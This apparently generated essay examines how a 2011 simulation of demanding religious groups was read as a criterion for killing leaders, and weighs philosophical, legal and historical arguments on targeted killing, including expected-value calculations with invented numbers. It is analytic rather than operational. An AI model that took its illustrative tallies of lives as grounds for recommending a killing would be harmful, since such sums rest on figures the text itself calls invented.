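# Acting on a model's recommendation to kill a leader, and the limits that analytic tools should carry

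## A simulation that implied a rule for killing leaders

Social scientists use computer simulations to study questions they cannot test on real people, such as why some religious groups outlast others or how a country copes with a sudden arrival of refugees. Policy analysts use the results to compare courses of action before a government pays for one. Occasionally a result favours an action that nobody set out to consider, which may be to kill somebody or cause a disaster. People then have to decide whether anyone may act on such a result, and what those who write the software should do about it in advance. Both questions arose with a modest academic model from 2011, although its makers had built it to answer a question about evolution.

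### The case

Wesley Wildman is a philosopher and ethicist at Boston University, and Richard Sosis is an anthropologist of religion. Their 2011 paper, "Stability of Groups with Costly Beliefs and Practices", addressed the old puzzle of why many groups survive despite demanding things that seem only to harm their members, from painful initiations to death for the cause. One would expect members to leave for less demanding groups. The evolutionary theorist Joseph Henrich had offered part of an answer in 2009. He argued that people distrust beliefs that are easy to profess and find a believer more convincing when he visibly sacrifices for his belief. Henrich showed mathematically that a whole population could adopt demanding practices and keep them. Shults, Wildman and Dignum (2018) explain in *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* that Wildman and Sosis extended this work to ask whether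 small, demanding groups could survive inside a larger population that did not share their ways, as terrorist groups do.

Wildman and Sosis wrote a program in which simulated people meet, judge one another's way of life, and join or leave groups accordingly. Groups that made heavy demands on their members lasted under a wide range of settings, and those that lasted tended to have a charismatic leader who practised what he preached. Wildman and Sosis drew practical advice from this, both for people who run such groups and for authorities who want to contain them. They advised the authorities to watch for leaders with these qualities and try to keep them from taking charge of a demanding group, but did not recommend killing them.

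The idea of killing leaders became public seven years later, in July 2018, when Wildman spoke to the journalist Sigal Samuel of The Atlantic. Her article, *Artificial Intelligence Shows Why Atheism Is Unpopular*, covered the Modeling Religion Project, a three-year effort to build simulations that politicians could use to compare policies. Wildman told her that his old result had "immediately implied an assassination criterion": leave a group alone if its leader is inconsistent, and kill the leader if he has the qualities that make groups last. He called this a shock and said he was deeply uncomfortable that his model had accidentally produced a criterion for killing religious leaders. He did not know whether anyone had used it to choose drone targets. He assumed that researchers with security clearances had already thought of it, but speculated, without offering evidence, that his paper might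 have led them there.

Wildman also worried about a model of religion in Norway. Its results suggested which conditions speed up secularisation, the decline of religion in a society, and therefore also ways to block it. He told Samuel that somebody who wanted a society to return to belief in the supernatural could achieve this by triggering an ecological disaster.

Samuel's article, which Brewster (2018) reposted in full on Usenet, includes a reply from Neil Johnson, a physicist who models terrorism. Johnson thought that Wildman was overstating the power of the models. Removing one factor might reliably stop secularisation in the program, but the program was "a cartoon of the real world", and the real parts may connect differently. Samuel took reassurance from this, concluding that if people overstate the power of the models, they overstate the ethical danger too. That is true only of the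 danger that a villain will use a model successfully. An official who trusts an inaccurate model could still kill someone because of it.

Mind Matters' *AI Has a (Wonderful) Plan for Your Life*, a commentary on Samuel's article, objected more bluntly that nobody needs a simulation to guess that a group might collapse without its leader. It added that history has many surprising exceptions, including Christianity, which survived the execution of Jesus.

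Wildman gave his fullest account in the 2018 conference paper, where each of the three contributors examined the ethics of their own model. His rule has three parts there, compared with two in The Atlantic. It says to remove the most charismatic and most consistent leaders of the groups that demand the most of their members. Other groups tend not to last long, so there is less reason to target them.

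None of these three traits involves violence. A strict monastery under a beloved abbot who follows every rule himself would score high on all of them. Wildman limits the rule to groups that advocate extremist violence, but he added that limit himself; the simulation was about how long groups last. Somebody has to decide separately which groups are dangerous and whether a given leader has done anything that could justify harming him.

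Wildman is a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. He grants that under a deontological ethics, which judges actions by the kind of act they are, nobody may apply the rule if killing is always wrong. On his own view, he writes, "killing for the greater good may be deemed morally preferable to doing nothing." The comparison is oddly narrow, because an official worried about a violent group usually has options besides killing its leader and doing nothing, several of which the 2011 paper had listed. Wildman also writes that those who carry out drone killings no doubt use clearly stated criteria and weigh them carefully beforehand. It is hard to see how he could know this, since he had told Samuel about the wall of secrecy around that work.

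Wildman examines his own design choices more closely, and concedes that his simplifications help to explain why the results suggested killing leaders. The program used one person to represent a whole group, though a real group may have several leaders. It also left out much of what draws people into extremism or holds them back, such as personal trauma and the moderating effect of belonging to several groups at once. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who replied to him in the same paper, was not much surprised by the outcome either. She inferred that his simulated people choose whatever serves their own wellbeing, in or out of the group, and she thought that an assassination strategy could easily follow, depending on how he had programmed the leader's influence.

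### How a finding becomes a recommendation

People inferred from the simulation's results that the best course was to assassinate the leader. No program searched for that option or printed it. Later accounts overstated the machine's role. The Prindle Institute's *Computer Simulations and the Ethics of Predicting Human Behavior*, an ethics commentary, describes a model that "suggested that the best course of action" was to assassinate the leader. The difference affects where one would look for a remedy.

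Wildman and Sosis built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many software individuals interact according to rules while the researcher observes what happens to the group. Dignum's example, in Shults and colleagues, is a simulated café. Each customer has a private attitude to smoking and ranks the importance of the law, the people around him and his own conscience. In every round he decides whether to come, stay or leave. Halfway through the 200 rounds, Dignum's team introduced a smoking ban. When more than half of the customers put the law first, the café did well under the ban, and non-smokers came in. When most customers followed the crowd and smokers had been in the majority, trade typically fell. The researchers wrote rules only for individuals, and the rise or fall in trade resulted from the customers' interactions.

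An optimisation tool, by contrast, searches a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated objective, the quantity that its user has set it to maximise or minimise. The options it may search are its option set. Members of Wildman's team give an example in Docuseek's *Simulating Religious Violence*, a documentary about their later work. A government has 100 million euros to help refugees integrate, which it could spend on cultural education, contact with local people, economic support, language classes or security. With an agent-based model, an analyst could try one way of dividing the money and see what happened to the simulated refugees. An optimisation tool would search the possible divisions and return the best one for a given objective, such as the number of refugees in work after five years.

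People choose both the objective and the options, and a careless choice of either can lead the software to select something they didn't intend. Suppose an analyst asks for the smallest number of unemployed refugees in the country, and somebody has included deportation among the options. Deporting every refugee brings the number to zero, so the software selects deportation. It cannot detect that the analyst didn't intend this. A lethal option, meaning an action whose intended means or foreseeable result is a person's death, can be selected in the same way if it is on the list and the objective leaves out the life of the person killed.

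The 2011 program contained no instruction to make groups collapse and no list of actions to choose from, and nobody removed a leader in any of the reported runs to see what followed. Readers of the results supplied the aim of destroying the group, the belief that a real group would behave like a simulated one, and killing as the means. Someone with the same aim could have publicized the leader's hypocrisy instead. If a leader's consistency holds a group together, this should weaken it, and Wildman and Sosis had suggested drawing attention to such behaviour in unwanted groups.

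Modellers commonly use a simulation to describe, predict or recommend, and each use is more demanding than the last. A descriptive model shows what would happen if people followed certain rules. The model of high-cost groups is descriptive, since nobody had fitted it to records of real groups. A predictive model must be right about something in the real world. LeRon Shults, a philosopher of religion who works with Wildman, reports an example in Shults and colleagues. His team tuned a model of religious belief on 11 countries in the 1990s, used it to forecast changes in 22 countries over the following decade, and found it up to three times as accurate as linear regression, a standard statistical method. In the article that Brewster reposted, Johnson called linear regression a weak rival and preferred to speak of the model's "opinion", as one would of a doctor's.

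Even a good forecast may not support a recommendation, which requires a forecast for each available action and a judgement about which outcome is better. Dignum points out that Shults's data could show that education and religious practice move together without showing that either causes the other, and an official who intervenes is relying on a causal link. Wildman's colleagues were sometimes careful about such limits. One says in Docuseek's film that the team had not created "a prediction machine", and another says he would have "no idea" how much religious violence to expect in the coming week.

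Any of these models can become part of a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. In a harmless example from the film, modellers in Virginia simulated a city's traffic and recommended new signal patterns and extra roads. The city council made the changes, but it could have refused. An officer who receives a ranked list of group leaders is formally in the same position, though a mistake about traffic lights is much easier to correct.

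### What there is to decide

Wildman speaks of assassination and drone killings almost interchangeably. Assassination is the killing of a public figure for political ends, and in law the word usually implies that the killing is unlawful. Targeted killing is the deliberate killing, by a state or an armed group, of a selected person who is not in its custody, whether or not the killing is lawful. An air force that tracks an enemy commander in wartime and kills him with a missile has carried out a targeted killing, perhaps lawfully. A gunman who shoots an opposition politician at a rally for political reasons has committed an assassination, and if a government sent him, it was also a targeted killing. Wildman's rule cannot distinguish between such cases, because charisma, consistency and the demands of a group do not determine whether there is a war or whether the leader takes part in it.

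The case raises three easily confused questions: whether an output of this kind may inform action at all; when, if ever, anyone may carry out the killing; and what the tool's builders must make it do or prevent it from doing. A pacifist could rule out the killing but still act on the 2011 findings by using them to discredit a violent preacher. A general who thinks some targeted killings are justified could still refuse to base one on a simulation that nobody has checked against real groups. He might also want lethal options kept out of the software because he expects tired subordinates to approve whatever option it ranks first.

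There are three main positions on the killing itself. The absolute position is that nobody may ever act on a recommendation to kill, whatever benefits the model forecasts. The position closest to Wildman's remarks is that the killing is permissible when the expected good is large enough to outweigh the harm. The last-resort position is that it is permissible only when the reasonable alternatives have failed or would fail. The Prindle Institute leans toward this last position, saying that assassination, if it is ever an option, should be "a very last resort".

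Suppose killing a leader would save twenty people, and capturing him would save fifteen at a risk the soldiers can accept. Someone who only adds up lives will favour the killing, because it saves more people even after counting the leader's death. Someone who holds the last-resort view will send the soldiers to capture him. If capture becomes impossible, both may favour the killing, but someone who holds the absolute view will still refuse.

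## The case for never acting on a lethal recommendation

Some people would refuse to kill a leader who cannot be captured, even if twenty people will die as a result. They answer the charge of indifference to the twenty by arguing that morality limits what one person may do to another, and that a count of survivors leaves those limits out. The philosophers they rely on were not pacifists and would let a policeman shoot a gunman who is firing into a crowd, but they reject treating a person's death as just another means to a good result.

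### Limits that stay out of the sum

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called rights "side constraints" on action. People may pursue their goals only in ways that violate nobody's rights, however important the goals are. Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of violations. Suppose a militia will murder five hostages unless an official murders an uninvolved man. An official who minimises violations will commit the murder, because one is fewer than five. Under a side constraint he must refuse, because the constraint governs his own conduct and the other five murders would be the militia's.

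Nozick defended side constraints by arguing that people live separate lives. A patient who endures the dentist's drill gets the benefit himself, but when one man dies for the sake of others, no larger being both suffers the loss and receives the gain. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," Nozick wrote. A consequentialist can give the dead man's life great weight, but a large enough benefit will outweigh it. A side constraint works like a hard constraint in software, which an option must meet before the program scores it.

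In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler found it puzzling that, if murder is so terrible, we should forbid one that would prevent five. Frances Kamm, who defends such constraints, answers that they express a status everyone has. If the official could permissibly kill the uninvolved man, others could also permissibly kill any of the hostages whenever that would save more lives. That explains what the constraint protects, though a hostage might reasonably prefer survival to the status.

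The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought some options should not even be considered. Her example in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) was arranging for a court to execute an innocent man. If someone thinks in advance that this might be an open question, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." One can offer a reason on her behalf, though she sounds unwilling to give one. An official who asks how many lives would justify framing an innocent man has already agreed to do it if the number is high enough.

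Immanuel Kant objected to the use of assassins on different grounds. The sixth preliminary article of his *Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids acts of war that would "make mutual trust impossible during some future time of peace", and gives the use of assassins and poisoners as examples. Enemies must eventually negotiate, and a ruler who expects an assassin has little reason to receive an envoy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes Kant's article in a 2011 conference paper, *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?*, along with a later passage in which Kant says that a state makes its subjects unfit to be citizens by using them as assassins. Waldron takes this second objection seriously and argues that the killer acquires a dishonourable character that he cannot put aside once the emergency is over.

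These writers' prohibitions differ in scope. Anscombe's absolute ban protects the innocent, meaning people who are not doing harm, and Nozick allowed force in self-defence. A leader who is directing a massacre may have become liable to be killed, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost his right not to be killed. So neither writer shows that killing a violent leader is always wrong. The ban on all killing that Wildman considers in Shults and colleagues is broader than the one most deontologists defend.

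Even the narrower ban counts heavily against his criterion, though, because an official who applies that criterion kills a man regardless of whether he is innocent. The absolute view is harder to defend when nobody doubts the leader's guilt, and its defenders need a different argument for that case.

### Waldron's objection to lists of people to be killed

Waldron first writes out the rule that a list of targets would require. Under this rule, named civilians may be targeted with deadly force if they are guilty of past terrorist atrocities, or if they are planning atrocities or are "likely to be involved in carrying them out" in future. A predictive model would be used to judge who is "likely" to be involved. He also considers a wartime rule that would allow killing civilians who share the guilt for unjustly starting or prolonging a war.

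Waldron next asks who else could use such a rule. People who argue for it picture Osama bin Laden as the target and themselves as the ones applying it, but once the rule is law, anyone can invoke it. In 1939 and 1940 Germany claimed that the Polish politicians it killed had been fomenting terrorism and aggression. Bin Laden himself described the killing of Americans as a response to terror in Arab lands. Waldron says these claims were false and made in bad faith, and he denies any moral equivalence between the people who made them and Western governments. But he argues that the rule would give such people a public justification that a flat ban denies them.

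Waldron then turns to governments he regards as his own side. During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces assassinated village officials with communist leanings under the Phoenix Program. One historian puts the number killed at 25,000 and another far lower. The South African government called the leaders of the African National Congress terrorists and killed some of them. In 1988 it tried to kill Albie Sachs, who lost an arm and an eye and later became a judge of the country's constitutional court. Britain denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they led Kenya and Cyprus. Waldron is certain that Britain would have used such a rule in the 1970s against Irish republicans, some of whom later sat in parliament.

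Wildman's criterion does badly on the same test. A colonial official who applied it in 1930 would have placed Gandhi near the top of the list, because Gandhi was charismatic, lived as he preached and asked great sacrifices of his followers. Only the requirement that the group advocate extremist violence would have protected him, and the official would have decided whether Gandhi's group met it.

Waldron responds to the objection that people abuse every legal rule, including self-defence, which murderers falsely plead and nobody proposes to abolish. He replies that the police investigate every killing for which someone claims self-defence, and that a court settles the doubtful cases. He expects governments to obstruct any similar inquiry into their targeted killings, partly for respectable reasons such as protecting informants. A review beforehand might help, and he believes the Israeli army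 has sometimes held one, but he wants a process that stops wrongful killings. In a case he discussed with the University of Otago, Nasser al-Awlaki asked American courts in 2010 to take his son Anwar, a US citizen, off a list of people to be killed. The courts declined to hear the case, and a missile later killed Anwar in Yemen.

The argument so far depends on how governments behave, so a trustworthy review process could in principle answer it. Waldron's last step concerns the reasoning behind the rule. Morality, he says, starts from a ban on all deliberate killing. The laws of war let soldiers kill enemy soldiers because a total ban would be futile, and centuries of fighting have shown that armies can be held to this limit. Nobody reached that permission by showing that soldiers deserve to die, so it is a mistake to look for a principle behind it and extend that principle to civilians who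 seem equally dangerous. Waldron points out that democracies put civilians in charge of their armed forces, so an enemy who reasoned this way could always find a civilian commander to kill, such as Winston Churchill.

The published version, *Justifying Targeted Killing with a Neutral Principle?* (Waldron, 2012), describes this style of argument as "moral opportunism and unreliable analogy". In the draft, Waldron concedes that a rule could be unfit for law and still correctly describe which killings are justified. That is a large concession for anyone who wants to show that every such killing is wrong. He later takes a firmer position in *Debating Targeted Killing* (Meisels and Waldron, 2020), a book-length debate with a defender of the practice, arguing that it is inherently wrong for governments to have a right to keep lists of named individuals to be hunted down and killed.

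### What officials did when killing was an option

Waldron's predictions about governments can be compared with the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), a detailed US Senate report that drew on sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses. It found that American officials had started plots to kill Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Fidel Castro of Cuba. Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officers sent poison to the Congo, but nobody gave it to Lumumba, and Congolese rivals killed him. The plots against Castro ran from 1960 to 1965 and involved gangsters, poison pills and, at the laboratory stage, exploding seashells, but all of them failed.

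The committee could not establish who had authorised the plots. Presidents and their advisers had demanded in strong language that the CIA get rid of Castro. Richard Helms, who ran its covert operations for part of this period, testified that "there were no limitations put on the means", and he took this to include killing. John McCone, the agency's director at the time, said that phrases like "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the government. Helms did not tell McCone about the plot involving gangsters until August 1963, partly because he assumed an earlier approval still held.

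The 2011 paper also gave broad advice, telling authorities only to try to keep certain leaders from taking charge. Wildman later used the plain word when he described the result as a criterion for assassination. The committee wanted subordinates to describe their proposals in "brutally frank language" because euphemism made it easier to propose a killing and harder for a superior to forbid one.

Senior officials had also discussed giving the CIA a general ability to assassinate, called "Executive Action". The committee concluded that having such an ability makes its use more likely, and that people may mistake permission to create it for permission to use it. Officials also could not always stop what they had encouraged. They had supplied guns to opponents of Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, and then asked them to call off his assassination. The plotters replied that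 the matter was their own affair, and shot him in May 1961.

All of this supports a ban on practical grounds. But officials ran these operations in secret and through hints, and a programme with written criteria and a named official responsible for each decision would avoid some of their faults. The committee also limited its condemnation to assassination "short of war", so it did not adopt the absolute view. Still, it judged the CIA's internal orders against assassination insufficient, because directors change and the temptation to use it returns, and it asked Congress for a flat statutory ban.

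President Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976. He had earlier tried to stop the committee's report from being published, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. This is the kind of obstruction Waldron expects. In November 2025 the Archive also reported, citing the press, that government lawyers were preparing to argue that President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela was a "narco-terrorist" and therefore a legitimate target. The Archive is a critic of the policy, but the episode suggests that much can depend on who applies the word "terrorist".

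### The leader whose death would prevent a massacre

Suppose a militia will kill a thousand villagers tomorrow if its leader gives the order. Nobody can capture him or warn the villagers, but a sniper has him in view. Most people think the sniper should fire. Several witnesses raised a similar case with the Church Committee, asking whether a ban on assassination should hold even against Adolf Hitler.

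The committee answered that, of the leaders it studied, only Castro had ever posed a physical threat to the United States, and then only during the missile crisis of 1962. Policymakers did not consider killing him during the crisis, and the committee thought that killing him might have made matters worse. For a truly exceptional emergency, it pointed to Abraham Lincoln, who took extraordinary measures in the Civil War and then submitted them to Congress for judgement. On this model the law makes no exception, and a president who acts in apparent conflict with it must disclose what he did and face the consequences. This may be a sensible way to govern, but it abandons the claim that killing a leader is always wrong.

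A strict absolutist has two other replies. He can say that the sniper is defending the villagers against a man who is about to attack them, which is closer to shooting the gunman in the crowd than to killing people on a list. That helps only if the attack is under way or very near, and a forecast that a charismatic leader's group will last for decades doesn't show that it is. Otherwise he must accept that the villagers will die and insist that the militia, not the sniper, will have murdered them. Many people find that impossible to believe when many villagers would die.

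Threshold deontology is the view that the limit on killing holds only until enough lives are at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended it in "Torture and the Balance of Evils" (1989). If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official may not kill one innocent person to save 50 or 500, but may do so to save 1,000. Nozick declined to say whether his own constraints could be broken to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

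Larry Alexander, in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), objected that any such number is arbitrary, because there is no reason the 1,000th life should make a murder permissible when the 999th did not. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges, such as the one between a few grains and a heap. The absolutist has a more practical worry, which is that whoever supplies the forecast can remove the limit by imagining a large enough disaster. If a model gives a 1 per cent chance that a preacher will start a war that kills 200,000 people, the expected loss is 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 lives, which is over the threshold even though there will probably be no war. Threshold deontologists can prevent this by requiring near certainty that the catastrophe will happen, but a simulation that nobody has tested against real groups could never provide it. With that requirement, their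 view forbids acting on the 2011 result as firmly as the absolutist's does.

### When nobody is sure who is innocent

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a more technical problem in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it deliberately, in which case shooting him is permissible, or he may be innocent, in which case an absolute ban on killing innocent people forbids it. Defenders of the ban must say how probable his innocence has to be before the ban applies. If any chance is enough, the ban would forbid shooting any attacker, because some doubt always remains, but if his innocence must be certain, the ban will hardly ever apply.

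The absolutist therefore needs a threshold somewhere in between, say a 5 per cent chance of innocence, above which killing is forbidden. Now suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different ten people, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either skier, considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, so the theory forbids shooting both.

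Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered in 2008 that we should not add up the chances in this way. A constraint protects each person separately, and the first skier is at no greater risk because a second is also at risk. This fits Nozick's thought about separate lives, but it is uncomfortable when applied to a list. If each of twenty people has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. An official who checked the names one at a time could approve all twenty while knowing that he would probably kill somebody innocent.

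Waldron's objection to lists avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on knowing who is innocent. An official always knows whether he is choosing a named person to be killed, so a ban on doing that requires no estimate of probability. The problem returns if the ban also covers unintended but foreseeable deaths. Cutting off a violent group's electricity might carry a one in 10,000 chance of killing a hospital patient, and a ban on every such risk would rule out most public policy. The absolute view is therefore more workable as a ban on intended killing, with some other principle to govern risk.

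### What may be done with the 2011 result

On this view, a researcher may study the 2011 finding about leaders, and an official may use it for the non-lethal measures that Wildman and Sosis proposed, but neither may count it in favour of killing anyone. If the model forecasts fewer attacks after a leader's death, the official gives that forecast no weight as a reason to kill him, whether the model is 60 or 99 per cent accurate.

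It is less clear whether anyone should ask a model the question at all. The Prindle Institute describes a comedy sketch in which a finance minister tells his aides to try "kill all the poor" in their economic simulation, then insists that he only wanted to see the result. The institute allows that gathering information may be harmless in itself, since a simulated disaster hurts nobody, but worries that someone will use a favourable forecast to justify the real thing. Anscombe's remark is aimed at people who treat the act as an open question, and a scholar who studies why groups survive need not be doing that. But a ministry that commissions a ranking of living leaders by the benefit of killing them has begun to build the kind of capability that the Church Committee said should never have been created. On the absolute view, the ministry should stop before the ranking is produced.

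## The case for killing when the expected good is large enough

If a ministry refuses to rank leaders for killing and a massacre follows, an official who holds the absolute view can say that only the killers did wrong. A consequentialist rejects that defence, because he holds people responsible for the deaths they could have prevented as well as those they cause. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this idea in 1973 with the story of Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, thinks Jim should obviously shoot. Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought this was probably the right answer but denied that it was obvious.

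Jim knows the outcome of each choice, but an official deciding whether to kill a leader has only estimates. Consequentialists disagree mostly about how much to trust those estimates.

### Tyrants and national leaders

The oldest form of the argument defends tyrannicide, the killing of a ruler who has seized power or abuses it. Athens put up statues of Harmodius and Aristogeiton, who killed the tyrant's brother in 514 BC, and Cicero praised the men who killed Julius Caesar in 44 BC. John of Salisbury defended the practice in the twelfth century, as did the Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana in 1599. Thomas Aquinas was more cautious, warning that a tyrant who survives a plot becomes more savage and that his successor may be worse. He retold the story of an old woman of Syracuse who prayed for her tyrant's health because each new one had been harsher than the last. Both celebrated killings support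 his warning. The surviving brother then ruled Athens more harshly, and Caesar's death led to civil war and then to rule by emperors.

In *The Moral Argument for a Policy of Assassination* (2004), the American philosopher Stephen Kershnar argued that the United States should in some cases adopt a policy of assassinating national leaders. He gave three arguments so that people with different moral theories could accept the conclusion. The first uses just war theory, the traditional principles on when and how to fight, which lets soldiers kill combatants. Kershnar counts some leaders as combatants because they cause an unjust campaign and directing it is an essential part of their office. He suspects that the theory is wrong about what makes someone a combatant, so he also argues from self-defence that a leader who starts a process that will probably cause great unjust harm is a threat and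 therefore liable to be killed. His third argument is consequentialist. He claims that the policy would be a vital tool against genocide and military aggression, and that the harm from misuse is unlikely to outweigh the gain.

Only this last argument adds up consequences. The other two depend on what the leader has done, so neither would permit killing a man merely because he met Wildman's criterion, no matter how many lives killing him would save.

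### One death compared with a war

Many people find assassination more shameful than war, although wars usually kill many more non-combatants, as an essay for E-International Relations points out. In *Just assassinations* (2013), an article in International Theory, Eamon Aloyo argues that widely accepted principles of just war theory sometimes require an assassination instead of a war or broad economic sanctions. Those principles limit the harm that anyone may do to innocent people, even as a side effect. Aloyo concludes that killing one powerful politician is the policy to choose if it would severely harm fewer innocents than any other policy. He also concludes that fewer wars are just than people commonly think. He adds that politicians who are to blame for a serious unjust threat are often liable to measures that would reduce it, though not always to lethal ones.

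Suppose a war to remove a dictator would kill 5,000 civilians, while a missile fired at him would kill ten bystanders and have a 30 per cent chance of making the war unnecessary. Firing the missile first would kill an expected 10 + 0.7 × 5,000 = 3,510 civilians, far fewer than going straight to war. But if an attempt that failed to prevent the war also made the war 50 per cent deadlier, the expected toll would be 10 + 0.7 × 7,500 = 5,260, and going straight to war would be better. The argument also holds only if war is a real alternative. Nobody would invade a country over the preacher of a small violent sect, so the fact that killing him would be better than an invasion is no reason to kill him.

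The philosopher Roderick Long had raised a related doubt in his *Comment on Stephen Kershnar's "The Moral Case for a Policy of Assassination"* (2003). He asked whether governments would assassinate leaders instead of fighting wars or while fighting them. Kershnar's stress on the human cost of war suggests that he meant assassination to replace war. Long observed that the United States had just combined the two in Iraq, where it tried to kill Saddam Hussein with bombs while invading. He also noted that if any threatened state may kill a foreign leader in its own defence, Iraq might have been justified in killing President George W. Bush.

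### A calculation with invented numbers

In Shults and colleagues, Wildman wrote that killing for the greater good may be preferable to doing nothing, a much weaker claim than Kershnar's or Aloyo's. He meant that his ethics did not rule out the killing, which does not show that it would be right. The paper also quotes a stricter test from the philosopher John Rawls, who says theories of this kind require an act to bring at least as much good as any other real possibility.

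Consider the leader of a violent group, again with invented numbers. If the killing succeeds, the group breaks up and 100 people live who would have died. If it backfires, revenge attacks or a more violent successor cost 40 lives. The attack itself costs six lives in every case, the leader's and those of five people near him. If it neither succeeds nor backfires, the group carries on as before. The expected number of lives saved is:

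(chance of success × 100) − (chance of backfire × 40) − 6

An analyst who puts the chance of success at 0.30 and the chance of backfire at 0.20 gets 30 − 8 − 6 = +16 and favours the killing. A colleague who puts them at 0.15 and 0.35 gets 15 − 14 − 6 = −5 and opposes it. They agree on the value of every life, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. The sign changes only because they disagree about both chances. If they differed only about success, the colleague would still get +1, and if they differed only about backfire, the colleague would get +10.

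The 2011 model did not estimate the chance that a killing would succeed or the chance that it would backfire, though researchers have tried to estimate them from past killings. Even if the model's link between a leader's qualities and his group's survival holds in real groups, that link alone can't show whether killing him would do more good than harm. A charismatic leader may be hard to replace, which raises the chance of success, but his followers may also be more willing to avenge him, which raises the chance of backfire. An official who considered only the first effect could choose the leaders whose deaths carried the greatest risk of backfire.

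Under Rawls's test, +16 would not be enough by itself to justify the killing. Suppose the authorities could discredit the leader instead, with a 0.25 chance of success, a 0.05 chance of backfire and no direct deaths. The expected value would be 25 − 2 = +23, so a consequentialist must choose that option, even though the killing is much better than doing nothing. But if new intelligence raised the killing's chance of success to 0.40, its value would rise to +26, and the consequentialist would switch to killing, even though the non-lethal method was still available and still had a positive expected value.

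All these figures measure the good in lives. Consequentialists may measure it differently. Shults, for example, argues in the same paper that promoting secularism may be right because it improves societies. He proposes nothing violent, but by that measure alone, a peaceful preacher's death could count as a benefit.

### Reasons to refuse a killing that scores well

Some consequentialists would tell officials never to make this calculation, because following a rule will do more good. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that a being with unlimited knowledge and no bias could work out the best act each time, but that ordinary people who try often deceive themselves and do better by keeping to firm rules. Brad Hooker went further in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Under his rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if nearly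 everyone accepted it.

Whether a ban on such killings belongs in that code depends on how well officials judge. Suppose they consider 100 killings, of which 20 would each save 16 lives and 80 would each lose 5. Carrying out all of them would save 320 lives and lose 400, so a ban would be better. If officials judged each case correctly 80 per cent of the time, they would approve 16 of the beneficial killings and 16 of the harmful ones. The net gain would be 256 − 80 = 176 lives, so judging case by case would be better than a ban. But judging case by case may miss some effects, such as the encouragement each killing gives to other states. If that encouragement led to ten more deaths per killing, the 32 killings would cause 320 extra deaths, which would outweigh the gain.

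J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, described keeping a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good as "rule worship". Hooker answers by adding to the code a duty to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules. This duty would allow the sniper to shoot the militia leader who is about to order a massacre. But Hooker then faces the same problem with exaggerated forecasts as the threshold deontologist.

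It is hard to measure how much one assassination encourages others, but a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that democracies have the most to lose from such encouragement. States rarely assassinate each other's leaders, even when they are close to war, perhaps because of a tacit understanding. If that understanding broke down, politicians who campaign in crowds would be easier to reach than a dictator who seldom leaves his compound. The historian Franklin Ford, quoted in a Prindle Institute commentary (2022), concluded from a long historical survey that political murder nearly always damaged the killers' reputation and their chances of lasting success. A consequentialist would also consider the effects on everyone else, and the institute warns of retaliation and wars of succession.

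People who favour a killing may also produce estimates that support it, without meaning to. Wildman writes that his team was not impartial, that "horrified fascination" helped draw them to violent groups, and that people lose sight of their moral assumptions because doing so helps them settle quickly on a plan. An official whose career depends on defeating a group has stronger reasons to be optimistic.

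It is easier to claim that a killing will do great good when nobody can check the benefits. *Assassination Makes Sense Sometimes*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, concedes that Russia will replace Igor Kirillov, a general killed in a bombing in Moscow in 2024, and that Iran will keep training nuclear scientists. It says the longer-term aim is to deter others from taking such jobs. That may work, but nobody can count the officers who turned down a promotion out of fear, so an analyst could credit deterrence with saving almost any number of lives.

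Kershnar tried to set such worries aside in a longer version of his paper, saying that he wanted the true criterion for just killing in wartime, which might differ from the criterion that would do most good if people adopted it. Long doubted that anyone proposing a policy can separate the two. A careful man might be entitled to shoot people who appear to threaten him, but he may not arm a paranoid bodyguard and tell him to do the same. Likewise, Long argued, citizens cannot simply hand their right of self-defence to a state with a record of abusing its powers. He did not think this ruled out assassination in every case.

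### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest and unbiased officials will carry out too many killings if several governments can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why by comparing the problem to an auction in which every bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bidder wins and has probably overestimated it. Similarly, when any one of several people can take an action for the common good, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

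In their model, each of N agents forms an estimate equal to the true value V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, an agent rightly holds back when his error is smaller than −V, which happens with probability F(−V). When the errors are independent, the chance that everyone holds back is F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose that killing a leader would cause five more deaths than it prevented, and that governments' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 lives. The two analysts above were 21 lives apart, so errors of this size are plausible. A single government would wrongly order the killing about 40 per cent of the time. With five governments, the chance that at least one would order it is about 92 per cent, and the others could not undo it.

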